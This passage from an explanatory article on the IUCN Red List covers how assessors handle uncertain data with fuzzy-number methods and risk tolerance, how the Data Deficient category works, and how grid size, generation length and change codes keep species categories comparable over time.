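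The range of plausible categories for a species can have a gap in the middle. A species may have a geographic range small enough for Endangered and definitely show one of the further signs that criterion B requires, while nobody knows whether it shows a second. It is Endangered if it does and Near Threatened if it doesn't. The IUCN tells assessors to choose the most plausible category and adds that this could be Vulnerable, even though neither answer would make the species Vulnerable. A Vulnerable listing would then be a compromise between the two possibilities.

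### The fuzzy-number method

Plausible ranges are hard to apply when a criterion combines several uncertain quantities. In *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000) proposed a method for carrying the uncertainty through to the category. At the time there were no specific guidelines for this, and assessors with different attitudes could reach different categories from the same data. The method did not change the criteria or thresholds. It has been part of the IUCN's guidance since 2001, according to the 2026 review by Akçakaya and colleagues.

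The method uses fuzzy numbers. The National Academies' *Uncertainty in Stock Assessment Methods and Models* describes a fuzzy number as a stack of intervals at levels from 0 to 1, widest at 0 and narrowest at 1. For a population with a best estimate of 270 and a plausible range of 180 to 400, the stack forms a triangle. It spans 180 to 400 at level 0, spans 225 to 335 at level 0.5, and narrows to 270 at level 1. If the best estimate is itself a range, the top is flat.

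The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

1. The assessor enters each quantity. RAMAS Red List, a program that implements the IUCN criteria with uncertain data, accepts a single number, a range, or a range with a best estimate.
2. The dispute tolerance determines the level at which to read the stack. At 0 the assessor uses the full range, and at 1 only the best estimate.
3. The program compares each range with the thresholds. If the whole range of 180 to 400 were below a threshold, the statement "the population is below the threshold" would be true, with a value of 1. If the whole range were above it, the value would be 0. When the range includes the threshold, the statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false.
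4. The program combines these results according to the "and" and "or" rules of the criteria, which gives a range of plausible categories.
5. The risk tolerance selects one category from that range.

The fourth step can be explained without the fuzzy arithmetic. Because a smaller population or geographic range never puts a species in a lower-risk category, the assessor can apply the criteria once with the most worrying plausible values and once with the most reassuring ones. The two results are the ends of the range of categories.

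Suppose the stream frog's surveyors are unsure of two figures. Their best estimate of its extent of occurrence is still 3,200 km², but it could be as much as 6,500 km² if the frog also lives in similar forest that nobody has searched. (The IUCN allows assessors to use such unconfirmed sites only for the upper bound.) The surveyors count four locations, but there could be three to seven. The frog is Endangered at the low values and Vulnerable at the high ones, because Endangered allows at most five locations.

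Measuring the extent of occurrence more accurately would not help settle the category. Even at 6,500 km², the frog would still be Endangered under B2 because its area of occupancy is small, as long as it had no more than five locations. The surveyors should check the number of locations, since the category depends entirely on it, which a single best estimate for each quantity would have hidden.

Other researchers have proposed Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each category. *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2012), by the inventors of the fuzzy method, replies that this approach may have merit but would need an explicit and objective way to assign likelihoods from uncertain data. If a botanist says that a plant probably has between 200 and 500 mature individuals, that statement doesn't determine how likely 250 is. The fuzzy method needs less information, but as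 a result it can't give the probability of each category.

### One population, three answers

The population with a best estimate of 270 mature individuals and a plausible range of 180 to 400 shows how much the choice of rule matters. If the figures are good enough to count as estimated and only criterion D applies, the species is Endangered with fewer than 250 mature individuals and Vulnerable with 250 to 999.

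| Rule | Figure compared with 250 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate | 270 | Vulnerable |
| Take the higher plausible category | 180 | Endangered |
| Use a risk tolerance of 0.45 | about 261 | Vulnerable |

The 261 comes from a simplified version of the method's last step, not the program's exact formula. A risk tolerance of 0 gives the lower bound, 0.5 the best estimate and 1 the upper bound, with a straight line between each pair of points. A setting of 0.45 is nine-tenths of the way from the lower bound to the best estimate, which gives 180 + 0.9 × (270 − 180) = 261. At 0.40, the most precautionary setting in the IUCN's range, the result is 252. The species would be classified as Endangered only at a risk tolerance below about 0.39.

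The answer is the same if the assessor treats the triangle as a probability distribution. The probability of fewer than 250 mature individuals is then about 25%. With a risk tolerance of 0.45, the assessor might choose Endangered if that probability were above 45%.

The last two rules in the table are both in the current guidelines, and both are meant to be precautionary. The IUCN advises assessors to list a species in the higher category when the plausible values span two or more categories of threat. It also recommends a risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49. For this population, the two rules give different categories. At a risk tolerance of 0.45, they would give the same category only if the best estimate were below about 258, which is almost at the threshold.

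The gap is larger when the data are poor. Suppose the best estimate is 900 and the plausible range is 240 to 2,000. The higher category is still Endangered, because the lower bound is below 250, but a risk tolerance of 0.45 gives a figure of 834, well within Vulnerable. Under the first instruction, the lower bound always decides the category, which is in effect a risk tolerance of 0, so a species looks more threatened when less is known about it. That is close to the worst-case reasoning that the IUCN warns against in the same section because it can make listings unrealistically precautionary.

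This difficulty might be resolved if the advice applies after assessors have excluded "extreme or unlikely values". If they narrowed the range from 180 to 400 down to 255 to 292, only Vulnerable would remain. In the fuzzy method, this would require a dispute tolerance of about 0.83, but the IUCN recommends a value near 0.

The 2001 text avoids most of the conflict. The IUCN told users of the software to use the program's preferred category, if it indicated one, and record the range. If the result was a range of threatened categories with no preferred one, they were to take the highest. The highest category was therefore a fallback for data too vague to favour one category. Under that rule, the population of 270 would be Vulnerable, with Endangered recorded as plausible. The current guidelines no longer include this condition and would be clearer with it.

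Under another rule from 2001, assessors were to list a species as Near Threatened if the preferred category was Least Concern but the range of possible categories extended into the threatened ones. The software's settings were also different then. They started at the midpoint, and assessors had to justify any change, especially one that made the result less precautionary.

### Whether the settings hide value judgements

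The choice of a number like 0.45 depends on how much worse it is to miss a species at risk than to raise a false alarm, and no one can measure that with a survey. Critics can therefore object that the settings are value judgements that look like measurements.

The IUCN agrees that the settings are subjective and reflect the assessors' values, and it doesn't prescribe fixed settings for the software because national bodies use it too. But for the global list, it wants all assessments to use one risk tolerance so that the categories are comparable. Assessors aren't allowed to change it for a species that is ecologically or economically important, likely to recover or expensive to save. Those factors can influence what people do about the species, but not its category.

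This reply deals with favouritism between species, but it doesn't make the setting neutral. The IUCN writes that the global setting should reflect "IUCN's values". The recommendation of "perhaps" 0.40 to 0.49 is also a narrow range rather than a single value.

Suppose assessors choose the higher category whenever its probability is greater than the risk tolerance. The fuzzy method does not define risk tolerance this way, but the comparison shows the value judgement behind each setting. At 0.5, a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At 0.45, a miss is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2 times, as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.40 it is 1.5 times as bad. To list the population of 270 as Endangered on a 25% probability, assessors would have to think a miss at least three times as bad. Conservationists might well think so, since extinction, unlike a false alarm, is permanent, and if they do, the recommended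 setting is too high.

The recovery criteria for the spectacled eider, a sea duck, make such judgements explicit. *Assessing recovery of spectacled eiders using a Bayesian decision analysis* explains that the criteria include a loss function, which puts a number on how bad a wrong listing decision would be at each rate of population growth. Because the function is written down, the researchers could criticise it. They doubted whether symmetrical losses, with no loss when the population is stable, reflected what the decision makers cared about. They still preferred this approach for its transparency, though they acknowledged that people find it hard to express their attitudes to risk as a loss function.

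Fixing the risk tolerance also can't control how assessors' attitudes affect the bounds they set earlier. An assessor who fears for a species can set the lower bound at 180, while a sceptical colleague can set it at 255. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* warns that assessors may be reluctant to move a species to a lower category if they think their project's funding depends on its status. It also warns of people with an agenda when a listing could affect trade in the species.

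*The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* also warns readers not to mistake the list's authority for complete objectivity, because many assessors have spent their careers on species they fell in love with. Their attachment is better evidence about which species get attention than about whether the categories are wrong. Affection might make an assessor too pessimistic, but it might also make them unusually well informed.

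### How far assessors differ

Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005) point out in *The consistency of extinction risk classification protocols* that people usually treat the data and the resulting categories as exact, as though the assessors had made no errors. Experiments and models suggest that the choice of assessor matters.

Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, asked eight assessors to judge 18 pairs of bird and mammal species. One species in each pair had since died out and the other had survived. Some assessors did substantially better than others, and their performance improved when they included uncertainty in their estimates and when they reached a consensus. Eight assessors are too few to estimate how much the thousands who work on the Red List differ, but the results support two of the IUCN's practices, plausible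 ranges and group judgement.

A much larger study, *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated*, used a model instead of an experiment and covered 6,520 reptile species that already had a Red List category. The researchers predicted each species' category as if different people had assessed and reviewed it, keeping everything else the same. The share of threatened species was lowest with the most optimistic people, higher in the actual assessments and highest with the most pessimistic people.

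The effect varied by region. In Oceania the choice of assessors made no difference, while in Madagascar and the Nearctic (most of North America) the actual assessments were already about as pessimistic as the model's pessimistic scenario. Most species that changed category in the optimistic scenario became Least Concern, so a lenient assessor could lead conservationists to overlook a species entirely.

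These are predictions, and nobody gave the same file to different assessors. Reptile experts specialise, so an assessor who looks pessimistic may have worked on species that were in more trouble than the model could detect. The study is therefore good evidence that categories vary with the assessor, but weaker evidence that assessors would disagree about the same species.

*Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* proposes several remedies, including numerical limits for vague terms, published case studies of difficult assessments and an online course that assessors must pass. For species in trade, it recommends involving people with opposing views, such as those who favour using the species and those who want to preserve it.

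Overconfidence may be harder to fix. The IUCN's separate method for estimating the probability that a species is already extinct also asks assessors for bounds. According to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species*, assessors had so far given narrower bounds than seemed prudent, although it was hard to be sure. In 2020, they could still choose whether to use the part of the IUCN's database that carries uncertainty through the criteria. Akçakaya hoped to make its use compulsory, and expected the main difficulty to be getting assessors to set their bounds in comparable ways.

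Narrow bounds can make all the later precautions ineffective. If an assessor gives the population of 270 a range of 255 to 290, the species is Vulnerable under all three rules in the table, whatever the dispute and risk tolerances are, and the documentation does not indicate that it might be Endangered.

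## The Data Deficient category

When the evidence is so poor that a species could belong anywhere from Least Concern to Critically Endangered, assessors can list it as Data Deficient instead of guessing. About one in seven assessed species was in this category in 2022. Conservationists disagree about how to treat these species while the data are missing. *Data Deficient birds on the IUCN Red List* (Butchart and Bird, 2010) called the category "probably the most controversial and misunderstood Red List category".

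### When assessors may use it

Under the official definition, which Kenyon College reprints, a species is Data Deficient when there is too little information to assess its extinction risk, directly or indirectly, from its distribution or population. Indirect evidence is often enough for an assessment, as it was for the invented stream frog that nobody had counted. A well-studied species can still be Data Deficient. For example, biologists may know what a bat eats and how it breeds, but not how many there are or how far its range extends.

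Assessors look at which categories are plausible. In the 2019 edition of its guidelines, the IUCN allowed a Data Deficient listing if both Least Concern and Critically Endangered were plausible. The current edition is stricter and requires all the categories from Least Concern to Critically Endangered to be equally plausible. If a beetle is probably Least Concern but has a small chance of being Critically Endangered, assessors could call it Data Deficient under the 2019 wording but would have to choose another category under the current one.

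When fewer categories are plausible, the two editions give these answers:

| Plausible categories | Listing |
|---|---|
| Near Threatened and the threatened categories | The most plausible one or, if none stands out, one chosen by risk tolerance |
| Least Concern and Vulnerable, equally | Near Threatened |
| Least Concern, Near Threatened and Vulnerable, equally | Near Threatened |
| Least Concern, Vulnerable and Endangered, equally | Near Threatened or Vulnerable |

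Under these rules, a species can stop counting as threatened because new evidence suggests it is at greater risk. Suppose a lizard could equally well be Least Concern, Vulnerable or Endangered. Assessors can list it as Vulnerable, which counts as threatened. If new evidence makes Critically Endangered plausible too, they can move it to Data Deficient, and it drops out of the threatened count.

The IUCN discourages liberal use of the Data Deficient category. Assessors must consider all five criteria and explain, for each one, why they can't apply it. If they skip one, the species stays Not Evaluated. When they have data for only part of a species' range, they should make several plausible assumptions about the rest and use the results as bounds. For a fish with catch records from one coast, they might assume that fishing on the other coasts is just as heavy, or half as heavy. When they lack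 data from the distant past, they should try criterion A4, because its period need not reach so far back. Doubt about whether an animal is a separate species is not a sufficient reason to list it as Data Deficient. Assessors should settle that question before they start, and then either assess the animal or leave it off the list.

### Species known from a single site

Biologists know some species only from the type locality, the place where someone collected the specimen used to describe the species. The IUCN has separate guidance for these species, and their category depends mostly on what people know about the place and how hard they have looked for the species.

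| What people know | Category |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the species' current status or possible threats | Data Deficient |
| The area is fairly well known and there are no plausible threats | Least Concern, unless the species meets A, B or C |
| Searches at the site and a reasonable number of other likely sites suggest at most 50 mature individuals | Critically Endangered under D |
| There is a significant or plausible threat | Depends on a full assessment; for example, Critically Endangered under B or C, or Vulnerable under D2 |
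| Searches have not found the species since the original specimen, and there are threats in the area | Possibly Extinct (a tag for Critically Endangered species) or Extinct may be appropriate |

The first two rows show how Data Deficient differs from Least Concern. A lack of known threats makes a species Least Concern only if people know the area well enough to have noticed a threat. Similarly, a lack of sightings is evidence of rarity only if somebody has searched.

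Two invented birds in the guidelines illustrate this. One is an island bird known from two specimens collected in 1851, a sighting in 1905 and a bushman's report of three birds in 1972. It may survive in two places popular with trekkers and bird watchers, who would probably have noticed a larger population. The IUCN therefore accepts an estimate of fewer than 50 mature individuals and lists the bird as Critically Endangered. This is more lenient than the rule that kept the tortoise in the previous section from meeting criterion D. The other is a hummingbird known from a single skin bought in Bogotá in the 1900s. The skin may have come from within a few hundred kilometres of the city, but traders there also sold skins from as far away as Ecuador. Nobody knows where to search, so the hummingbird is Data Deficient.

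### Three kinds of missing data

Akçakaya and colleagues write that the IUCN has distinguished three types of Data Deficient species since 2008. The IUCN's 2019 guidelines contain only two tags, and according to them most Data Deficient species need neither. The third type is presumably this untagged majority, which are simply poorly known.

The tag "unknown provenance" is for species like the hummingbird, whose specimens have no usable location. The other tag applies when doubtful taxonomy explains the lack of information. For example, a bird known from one specimen in Borneo, another in Sumatra and a few reports from Brunei might be a real but very rare species, or it might be a hybrid or a rare colour form, in which case there may be no population to find.

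The distinction helps in deciding what to do next. An expedition can help with most untagged species. It won't help much with the hummingbird until somebody works out where the skin came from. For the possible hybrid, re-examining the specimens may be more useful than searching the forest.

### How common the category is

Cazalis, Santini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Prioritizing the reassessment of data-deficient species on the IUCN Red List* that 20,469 species were Data Deficient in 2022, 14% of those assessed. The share was 13% for reptiles, 19% for fishes and 29% for dragonflies and damselflies, but only 0.4%, or 47 species, for birds. BirdLife, which coordinates bird assessments, gives a total of 37 bird species on its page *Data Deficient Species*.

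Birds are popular, so there is more information about them, but Cazalis and colleagues also credit a systematic effort to use indirect evidence. In other groups, assessors may inflate the number of Data Deficient species by overlooking evidence such as habitat loss, or by demanding more certainty than the guidelines require. The label therefore partly reflects how assessors work, and they might be able to replace it for many species by re-examining existing data.

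According to Akçakaya and colleagues, the share of Data Deficient species rose at first but has been falling for a decade, probably because of better data and guidance. In 2016 the IUCN added its section on when not to use the category, which fits the timing of the decline. But the share can also fall without anyone learning more about a Data Deficient species, if newly assessed groups such as trees have a lower proportion of them.

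### What these species turn out to be

Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, used machine learning to predict which Data Deficient species are threatened. They trained a model on three quarters of the 28,363 species they had from other Red List categories and held back the rest for testing. They gave it more than 400 variables, including each species' taxonomic class, the size of its range, where people had recorded it, and the climate and human pressures there. When they applied the model to 7,699 Data Deficient species with range maps, it classified 56% as threatened, twice the 28% among species in other categories.

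The model classified 85% of the held-back species correctly, but calling every species safe would have been right 75% of the time, because three-quarters of them were not threatened. When the model classified a species as safe, it was right in 92 to 93% of cases. Of the species it classified as threatened, only 60% of the marine ones and 67% of the others actually were.

A later update of the Red List provided a more relevant test, because assessors gave a category to 123 species that had been Data Deficient when the researchers trained the model. The model had classified 94 of them (76%) correctly. About half of the 123 species (62) turned out to be threatened, including 76% of those the model had classified as threatened and 23% of those it had classified as safe. If the same rates hold for all 7,699 species, about 53% are threatened, which is close to the original prediction. However,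 the sample is small, and assessors don't choose species for reassessment at random.

The overall figure averages over large differences between groups. Borgelt and colleagues predicted that 960 of 1,130 Data Deficient amphibians (85%) are threatened, but only about 40% of ray-finned fishes and 26% of sharks and rays. An earlier study they cite put the amphibian figure at 63% but considered this too low.

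Borgelt and colleagues predicted that 59% of Data Deficient reptiles are threatened, while *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* puts the figure at 29%, compared with 21% of assessed reptiles. Each study covered more than 1,000 Data Deficient reptiles, so a difference in species is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The models' errors may explain more. In testing, the second study's model classified 90% of species correctly but missed about 30% of the threatened ones, so its figure may be too low. Borgelt and colleagues' model was more prone to false alarms, so their figure may be too high.

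Habitat-based models give even lower figures. In the study of land birds and mammals described earlier, Santini and colleagues predicted that 19% of Data Deficient birds and 22% of Data Deficient mammals were threatened. But they assumed that animals occupy all suitable habitat, and their method detected only 27% of the mammals that the Red List classifies as threatened. Comparing groups within the study is a better guide. The method classified only about 11% of all the mammals as threatened, half the share among the Data Deficient ones.

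Sharks and rays are an exception to the general pattern. Dulvy, Fowler and colleagues (2014), in *Extinction risk and conservation of the world's sharks and rays*, reported that 487 of 1,041 species were Data Deficient. They predicted risk from body size, depth and geographic range, because large species in shallow water are the most exposed to fishing and the least able to withstand it. They estimated that at least 68 of the 487 were likely to be threatened, a lower share than among the species with a category. Many of the Data Deficient species live on deep slopes, where there is less fishing and less research. The figure of 68 is a minimum because about a fifth of the Data Deficient species lacked the data the model needed.

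| Group | Source | Data Deficient species predicted to be threatened | Species with a category that are threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups in the study | Borgelt and colleagues | 56% | 28% |
| Amphibians | Borgelt and colleagues | 85% | 39% |
| Mammals | Borgelt and colleagues | 61% | 26% |
| Reptiles | Borgelt and colleagues | 59% | 19% |
| Reptiles | *Automated assessment* | 29% | 21% |
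| Sharks and rays | Dulvy and colleagues | at least 14% | 33% |

New records can raise or lower concern about a Data Deficient species. The red-crested tree rat, a Colombian rodent, had been missing since 1898 when one turned up at the door of an ecolodge in 2011. According to Undark's *Conservation Purgatory* (2016), it has since been listed as Critically Endangered. *Elattoneura campioni*, a damselfly, had no records in the main public database when assessors evaluated the species in 2010. Cazalis and colleagues later found 29 there, which suggest that it is more widespread than people had thought.

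The same researchers also examined 180 Data Deficient species that had recently been reassessed. Of these, 107 received a category and 73 remained Data Deficient. The researchers warn that species with many new records tend to be common, so reassessing them first will mostly produce Least Concern listings. Prioritizing species that are losing habitat tends to produce threatened listings instead. For example, the range of the bat *Hypsugo vordermanni* has lost 31% of its forest over the assessment period, which may be enough for Vulnerable under criterion A.

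### Who passes them over

The IUCN writes that Data Deficient and Not Evaluated species "should not be treated as if they were not threatened", but people often treat them that way. Conservation laws and policies target formally threatened species, as Cazalis and colleagues point out, so they may not protect Data Deficient ones. Large donors such as the Global Environment Facility use Red List data to decide what to fund, and *Automated assessment* reports that decision-makers generally do not give Data Deficient species priority.

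Borgelt and colleagues note that the Red List Index, which governments use to track progress towards biodiversity targets, also excludes Data Deficient species, and that studies linking trade to species loss have ignored them. If half of them are threatened, such measures misrepresent where the danger is greatest.

*Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* (Hayward, Verdon-Kidd and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than half of Data Deficient amphibians have less than 1% of their estimated range inside protected areas. The paper's own maps show Data Deficient animals concentrated in tropical South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, but not always in the places that conservationists already recognise as rich in species, a mismatch that is clearest in the Amazon and West Africa. Conservation money spent on the recognised hotspots will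 therefore miss many of these animals, and the shortage of data will persist.

### Should "unknown" mean "threatened"?

Some conservationists want to reverse the default. Parsons, a marine biologist writing about whales and dolphins, proposed treating Data Deficient species as threatened until someone shows they are not. The argument is that a species can die out before anyone surveys it, and that the people least able to afford surveys often live where the poorly known species are.

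The Red List criteria already apply this principle in one place, criterion A, where a decline with an unknown cause can lead to a more severe listing. But criterion A still requires evidence that the species declined, whereas under the proposal a lack of knowledge would be enough by itself.

One objection is cost. Adding the 20,469 species listed as Data Deficient in 2022 to the 50,633 listed as threatened in December 2026 would make the threatened list about 40% longer. If half of the additions were threatened, the other half, about 10,000 species, would be false alarms competing for the same money as species with documented declines.

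Another objection is that readers would learn less from the Red List. If the rule had applied to sharks and rays in 2014, 64% of them would have counted as threatened, while Dulvy and colleagues estimated the true share at about a quarter. Much of the difference would have come from deep-water species that people knew almost nothing about. An assumed listing would also have no criteria code for readers to check, and it would hide which species most need research unless the IUCN marked them separately. BirdLife, for example, treats Data Deficient birds as a high priority for new information.

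The case for the proposal depends on the taxonomic group. Suppose the IUCN listed a species as threatened whenever the probability was higher than its recommended risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49, the simplified reading used in the previous section. Data Deficient amphibians, at 85%, would qualify easily, while sharks and rays, at 14%, would not. Reptiles would qualify at 59% but not at 29%. At the lower figure, listing them would be justified only if a miss were at least about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A single default for all Data Deficient species, whether threatened or not threatened, is therefore hard to defend on this evidence.

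Borgelt and colleagues suggest using their predicted probabilities for individual species instead of a blanket rule. Cazalis and colleagues object that models of this kind are poor at predicting categories other than Least Concern and don't show which Red List criterion a species meets, so assessors can't base a listing on them. This is a good reason to keep the predictions out of the official category, but a weaker reason for funders to ignore them when choosing where to send a survey team. Governments and funders could also give provisional protection to Data Deficient species in high-risk groups without the IUCN changing the label.

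### Who has a reason to collect the data

The choice of default also affects who gains from a survey. Suppose a company wants to log a forest where a Data Deficient frog lives, and the law protects only threatened species. The company has no reason to pay for a survey, because the result can only hurt it or change nothing. Conservationists would gain from a survey if it led to a threatened listing, which would protect the frog, but they may struggle to raise money for a species that funders overlook.

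If the law treated the frog as threatened, the incentives would be reversed. The company would gain from showing that the frog is common, and it probably has more money for fieldwork than the local university. But conservationists would have less reason to look, because new data could only remove the protection. The company could also choose surveyors and sites likely to give the answer it wants, so someone independent would have to review the work.

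This incentive exists only where somebody wants to use the land or catch the species. Nobody stands to gain from proving that an obscure cave snail is safe, so it might stay on the threatened list indefinitely. If Data Deficient brought the same protection as Vulnerable, a busy assessor who feared for a species would also have less reason to look for the indirect evidence that the IUCN wants assessors to use.

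Under either default, even a little data reduces the problem. Cazalis and colleagues found that a species with no records in the public database was unlikely to have a category. The probability rose steeply with the first few records and levelled off after a few tens. A funder or a law could therefore put a time limit on provisional protection and provide money for a basic survey in the meantime, so that neither the company nor the conservationists could benefit for long from leaving the frog unstudied.

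## How categories are kept comparable over time

A species' category can change because the species is doing better or worse, because someone has found more of it, or because an assessor measured it differently. Anyone using the Red List to track the state of nature has to separate real changes from changes in knowledge or method. The IUCN therefore has rules for how to measure each quantity, when to move a species to another category, and how to record the reason.

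### A threshold belongs to one way of measuring

According to IUCN, each threshold is valid only for a quantity measured as its definition requires. Some published studies have ignored this, for example by applying criterion A's percentages to declines over the wrong period, or by comparing extent-of-occurrence limits with areas calculated using the method for area of occupancy. IUCN treats such results as invalid, however good the data.

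A species' measured area of occupancy depends on the grid used to measure it. Assessors lay a grid over a map, count the cells where the species occurs and multiply by the area of a cell. A cell counts in full even if the species lives in only one corner of it, so larger cells usually give a larger total. In the guidelines' example, the same distribution measures 10, 24 or 48 square units on different grids.

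If the units are kilometres, all three figures are within the limits for Endangered under criterion B2. But if a plant had 45 patches like this one, too far apart to share cells, and met B2's other conditions for Endangered, its category would depend on the choice of grid.

| Width of a cell | Occupied cells in one patch | Area of one patch | Area of 45 patches | Category under B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
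| 1 km | 10 | 10 km² | 450 km² | Endangered |
| 2 km | 6 | 24 km² | 1,080 km² | Vulnerable |
| 4 km | 3 | 48 km² | 2,160 km² | Not threatened |

The IUCN requires the 2-kilometre grid, so the plant is Vulnerable. Assessors may not use a finer grid for this purpose, even if they have a better map, because the thresholds are based on cells of 4 km² and a finer grid would put too many species in high-risk categories. If cells were at least 3.2 km wide, no species could be Critically Endangered under B2, because a single occupied cell would exceed the limit of 10 km².

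The IUCN measures area of occupancy on a grid of 2 km by 2 km cells, which can greatly overstate the area a river species occupies. A fish that lives along 100 km of a stream 5 metres wide occupies about half a square kilometre of water, but at least 200 km² on the grid. The IUCN accepts this because nearly every stream species would count as threatened under criterion B2 if only the water were measured.

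If assessors have only an old figure from another grid, they can convert it. In the example, the measured area grows from 10 to 48 km² as the cell area grows from 1 to 16 km², which gives an exponent of log(48/10) / log(16/1), or 0.566. The estimate for cells 2 km wide (4 km²) is then 48 × (4/16)^0.566, or about 22 km², close to the true 24. Using only coarser grids is riskier, as the figures for cells 4 and 8 km wide give an estimate of 36 km², 50% more than the true area.

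The thresholds are the same for all species, but some definitions vary with the organism. When counting the mature individuals of a fungus, assessors may count each visible fruiting body as ten individuals if the bodies are at least 10 metres apart, because nobody can see how far the fungus extends underground. In a strictly monogamous species with 100 males and 500 females, the number of mature individuals could be as low as 200.

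### One percentage for short and long lives

Criterion A measures declines over three generations or ten years, whichever is longer. Generation length is the average age of the parents of newborn individuals. With good data, assessors can calculate it as

G = Σ x·lₓ·mₓ / Σ lₓ·mₓ

where x is age, lₓ is the share of newborns that survive to that age, and mₓ is the average number of offspring at that age. Few species have such data, so the guidelines also allow shortcuts. One is the age at first reproduction plus a fraction of the reproductive lifespan, which two studies of mammals put at about 0.29. A mammal that breeds from age 4 to age 24 then has a generation length of 4 + 0.29 × 20, or about 10 years, and its period under criterion A is 30 years.

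A 50% reduction therefore means losing 6.7% a year for a vole assessed over 10 years, 2.3% for the mammal assessed over 30, and 0.66% for a turtle assessed over 105. Akçakaya and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that hunting or habitat loss can reduce any species quickly, but species with long generations recover much more slowly. If assessors used ten years for every species, a turtle population shrinking by 1.5% a year would show only a 14% reduction and would not qualify, although it would lose about 80% in three generations.

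For exploited species, assessors must use the generation length from before the exploitation began. Hunters often kill the oldest animals, which lowers the average age of parents. If assessors used the resulting shorter generation length, they would measure the decline over a shorter period and might choose a lower category, which could lead to more hunting.

### Up at once, down after five years

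When a species meets the criteria for a higher category, assessors should move it up without delay. They can move it down only when it has met none of the criteria for its current category for at least five years. The five years start in the year the species stopped qualifying, according to the data, regardless of when it was last assessed. If that year is unknown, the five years start with the current assessment.

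Suppose a parrot is listed as Endangered because it has 240 mature individuals, below the limit of 250. The population reaches 260 in 2027. If it stays above the limit and meets no other criterion for Endangered, assessors can list it as Vulnerable five years later, in 2032. If it falls to 245 in 2030, the wait starts again. Without this rule, the parrot's category could change every time a few nests failed, but the rule also makes the list lag behind recoveries. The list can lag behind declines too. Species should move to a higher threat category without delay, but this happens only once somebody reassesses them, which may take ten years.

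Assessors can correct a mistaken listing without the five-year wait, once they have checked the species against all the criteria. A species can leave the Extinct in the Wild category only after five years or once the reintroduced population has produced viable offspring, whichever takes longer.

### Two species that rise from 150 to 400

Assessors must record every change of category as genuine or non-genuine. A genuine change means the species' situation has improved or deteriorated enough to cross a threshold. Non-genuine changes come from new information, revised criteria, a different view of what counts as one species, or an error.

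The guidelines illustrate the test with two invented species. Assessors listed both as Endangered at an estimated 150 individuals each, and each now has 400, which makes it Vulnerable. Surveyors have also discovered a previously missed subpopulation of each species.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Known population at the previous assessment | 150 | 150 |
| The same population now | 350 | 200 |
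| Newly discovered subpopulation | 50 | 200 |
| Total now | 400 | 400 |
| Total at the previous assessment, with hindsight | 200 | 350 |
| Reason for the change | Genuine | New information |

Species A was Endangered before, since it had only 200 individuals even with the undiscovered animals included, and population growth then took it past 250. Species B already had 350 individuals, because the subpopulation that surveyors had missed was stable, so it should have been Vulnerable all along. Species B also grew by 50 animals, but assessors cannot use both codes, so its record shows no genuine improvement.

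The codes matter for the Red List Index, which tracks genuine changes across whole groups of species. If the index included discoveries, a well-funded survey could look like a conservation success. Assessors sometimes also have to backdate a change. They moved the Ethiopian bush-crow from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but the records suggested its ten-year decline had first passed 50% between 1994 and 2000. They therefore assigned the deterioration to that period.

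A category change also counts as non-genuine if it results from a change in assessors' attitude to risk or in the guidelines. This keeps it out of the trend, provided that assessors recognise it. Assessors often learn more about a species at the same time as its status really changes. They then have to work out what the earlier category should have been, using data that were too poor to get it right the first time.

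### Fixed criteria, changing guidelines

The criteria and their thresholds have not changed since 2001, but the IUCN has updated the guidelines 16 times, according to Akçakaya and colleagues. Their 2026 review cites version 16, from March 2024, as the current edition, and there appears to be no later one.

The IUCN expects most updates to its guidelines to add detail without changing the substance, but some have changed a threshold's effect while leaving the threshold itself the same. For example, the 2001 text allows assessors to exclude gaps in a species' distribution from its extent of occurrence, but the guidelines now strongly discourage this for criterion B1. The measure is meant to show how widely the risks to a species are spread, and two distant populations are less likely to burn in the same fire even if nothing lives between them. Including the gap makes the area larger, which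 can move the species to a lower threat category. This happened to many of the species that moved down after assessors began to measure the range more consistently.

The IUCN is working on a faster procedure for small revisions, such as bringing the official definitions into line with the guidelines. For major changes, including new criteria and different thresholds, Akçakaya and colleagues set out six conditions:

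1. There must be a causal reason to expect the proposed measure to affect extinction risk over 10 to 100 years, and data that show a statistical link.
2. Researchers must test that link against something other than existing Red List categories. A measure that matches the categories closely is probably redundant, and a poor match doesn't show which of the two is wrong.
3. They must consider both false alarms and misses.
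4. Tests on past cases or simulated species must show that a new measure or criterion reduces uncertainty or moves some species to a higher category.
5. The measure must apply to most kinds of organisms and be practical for several groups.
6. The overall level of risk that each category represents must stay about the same, so that trends remain comparable.

The reviewers know of no major proposal in the scientific literature that meets all six. The existing thresholds might not have met them either, since the IUCN settled them largely by consultation and acknowledges that they have no formal justification. It still makes sense to hold new proposals to a higher standard, because any major change would interrupt a record of more than two decades, but doing so also makes weaknesses in the current rules harder to fix.

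### Who checks an assessment, and how to challenge it

A Red List Authority, usually one of the IUCN's specialist groups, is responsible for each group of species. For example, the Cat Specialist Group covers the cat family, and BirdLife International covers all birds. The procedural rules for 2017 to 2020 (IUCN, 2016) require at least one named reviewer who had no direct part in the assessment. The reviewer may belong to the same specialist group as the assessors, however, and so may share the group's views. Assessors and reviewers must declare conflicts of interest, and IUCN staff make the final checks. BirdLife also invites outsiders to comment before it decides, and publishes proposed changes and the evidence for them on its *Red List Changes Forum*.

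Anyone can challenge a published listing, but only on the basis of the criteria and the supporting documents. Economic or political objections do not count. The 2016 rules set out these steps:

1. The challenger first tries to settle the matter informally with the assessors. If that fails, they submit a petition of at most two pages.
2. If the petition is valid, the two sides have four months to reach agreement.
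3. If they can't agree, each side has another four months to submit its case in up to eight pages. The petition lapses if the petitioner misses the deadline, but continues if the Red List Authority does.
4. The Standards and Petitions Committee, which may consult outside experts in confidence, issues a reasoned ruling.

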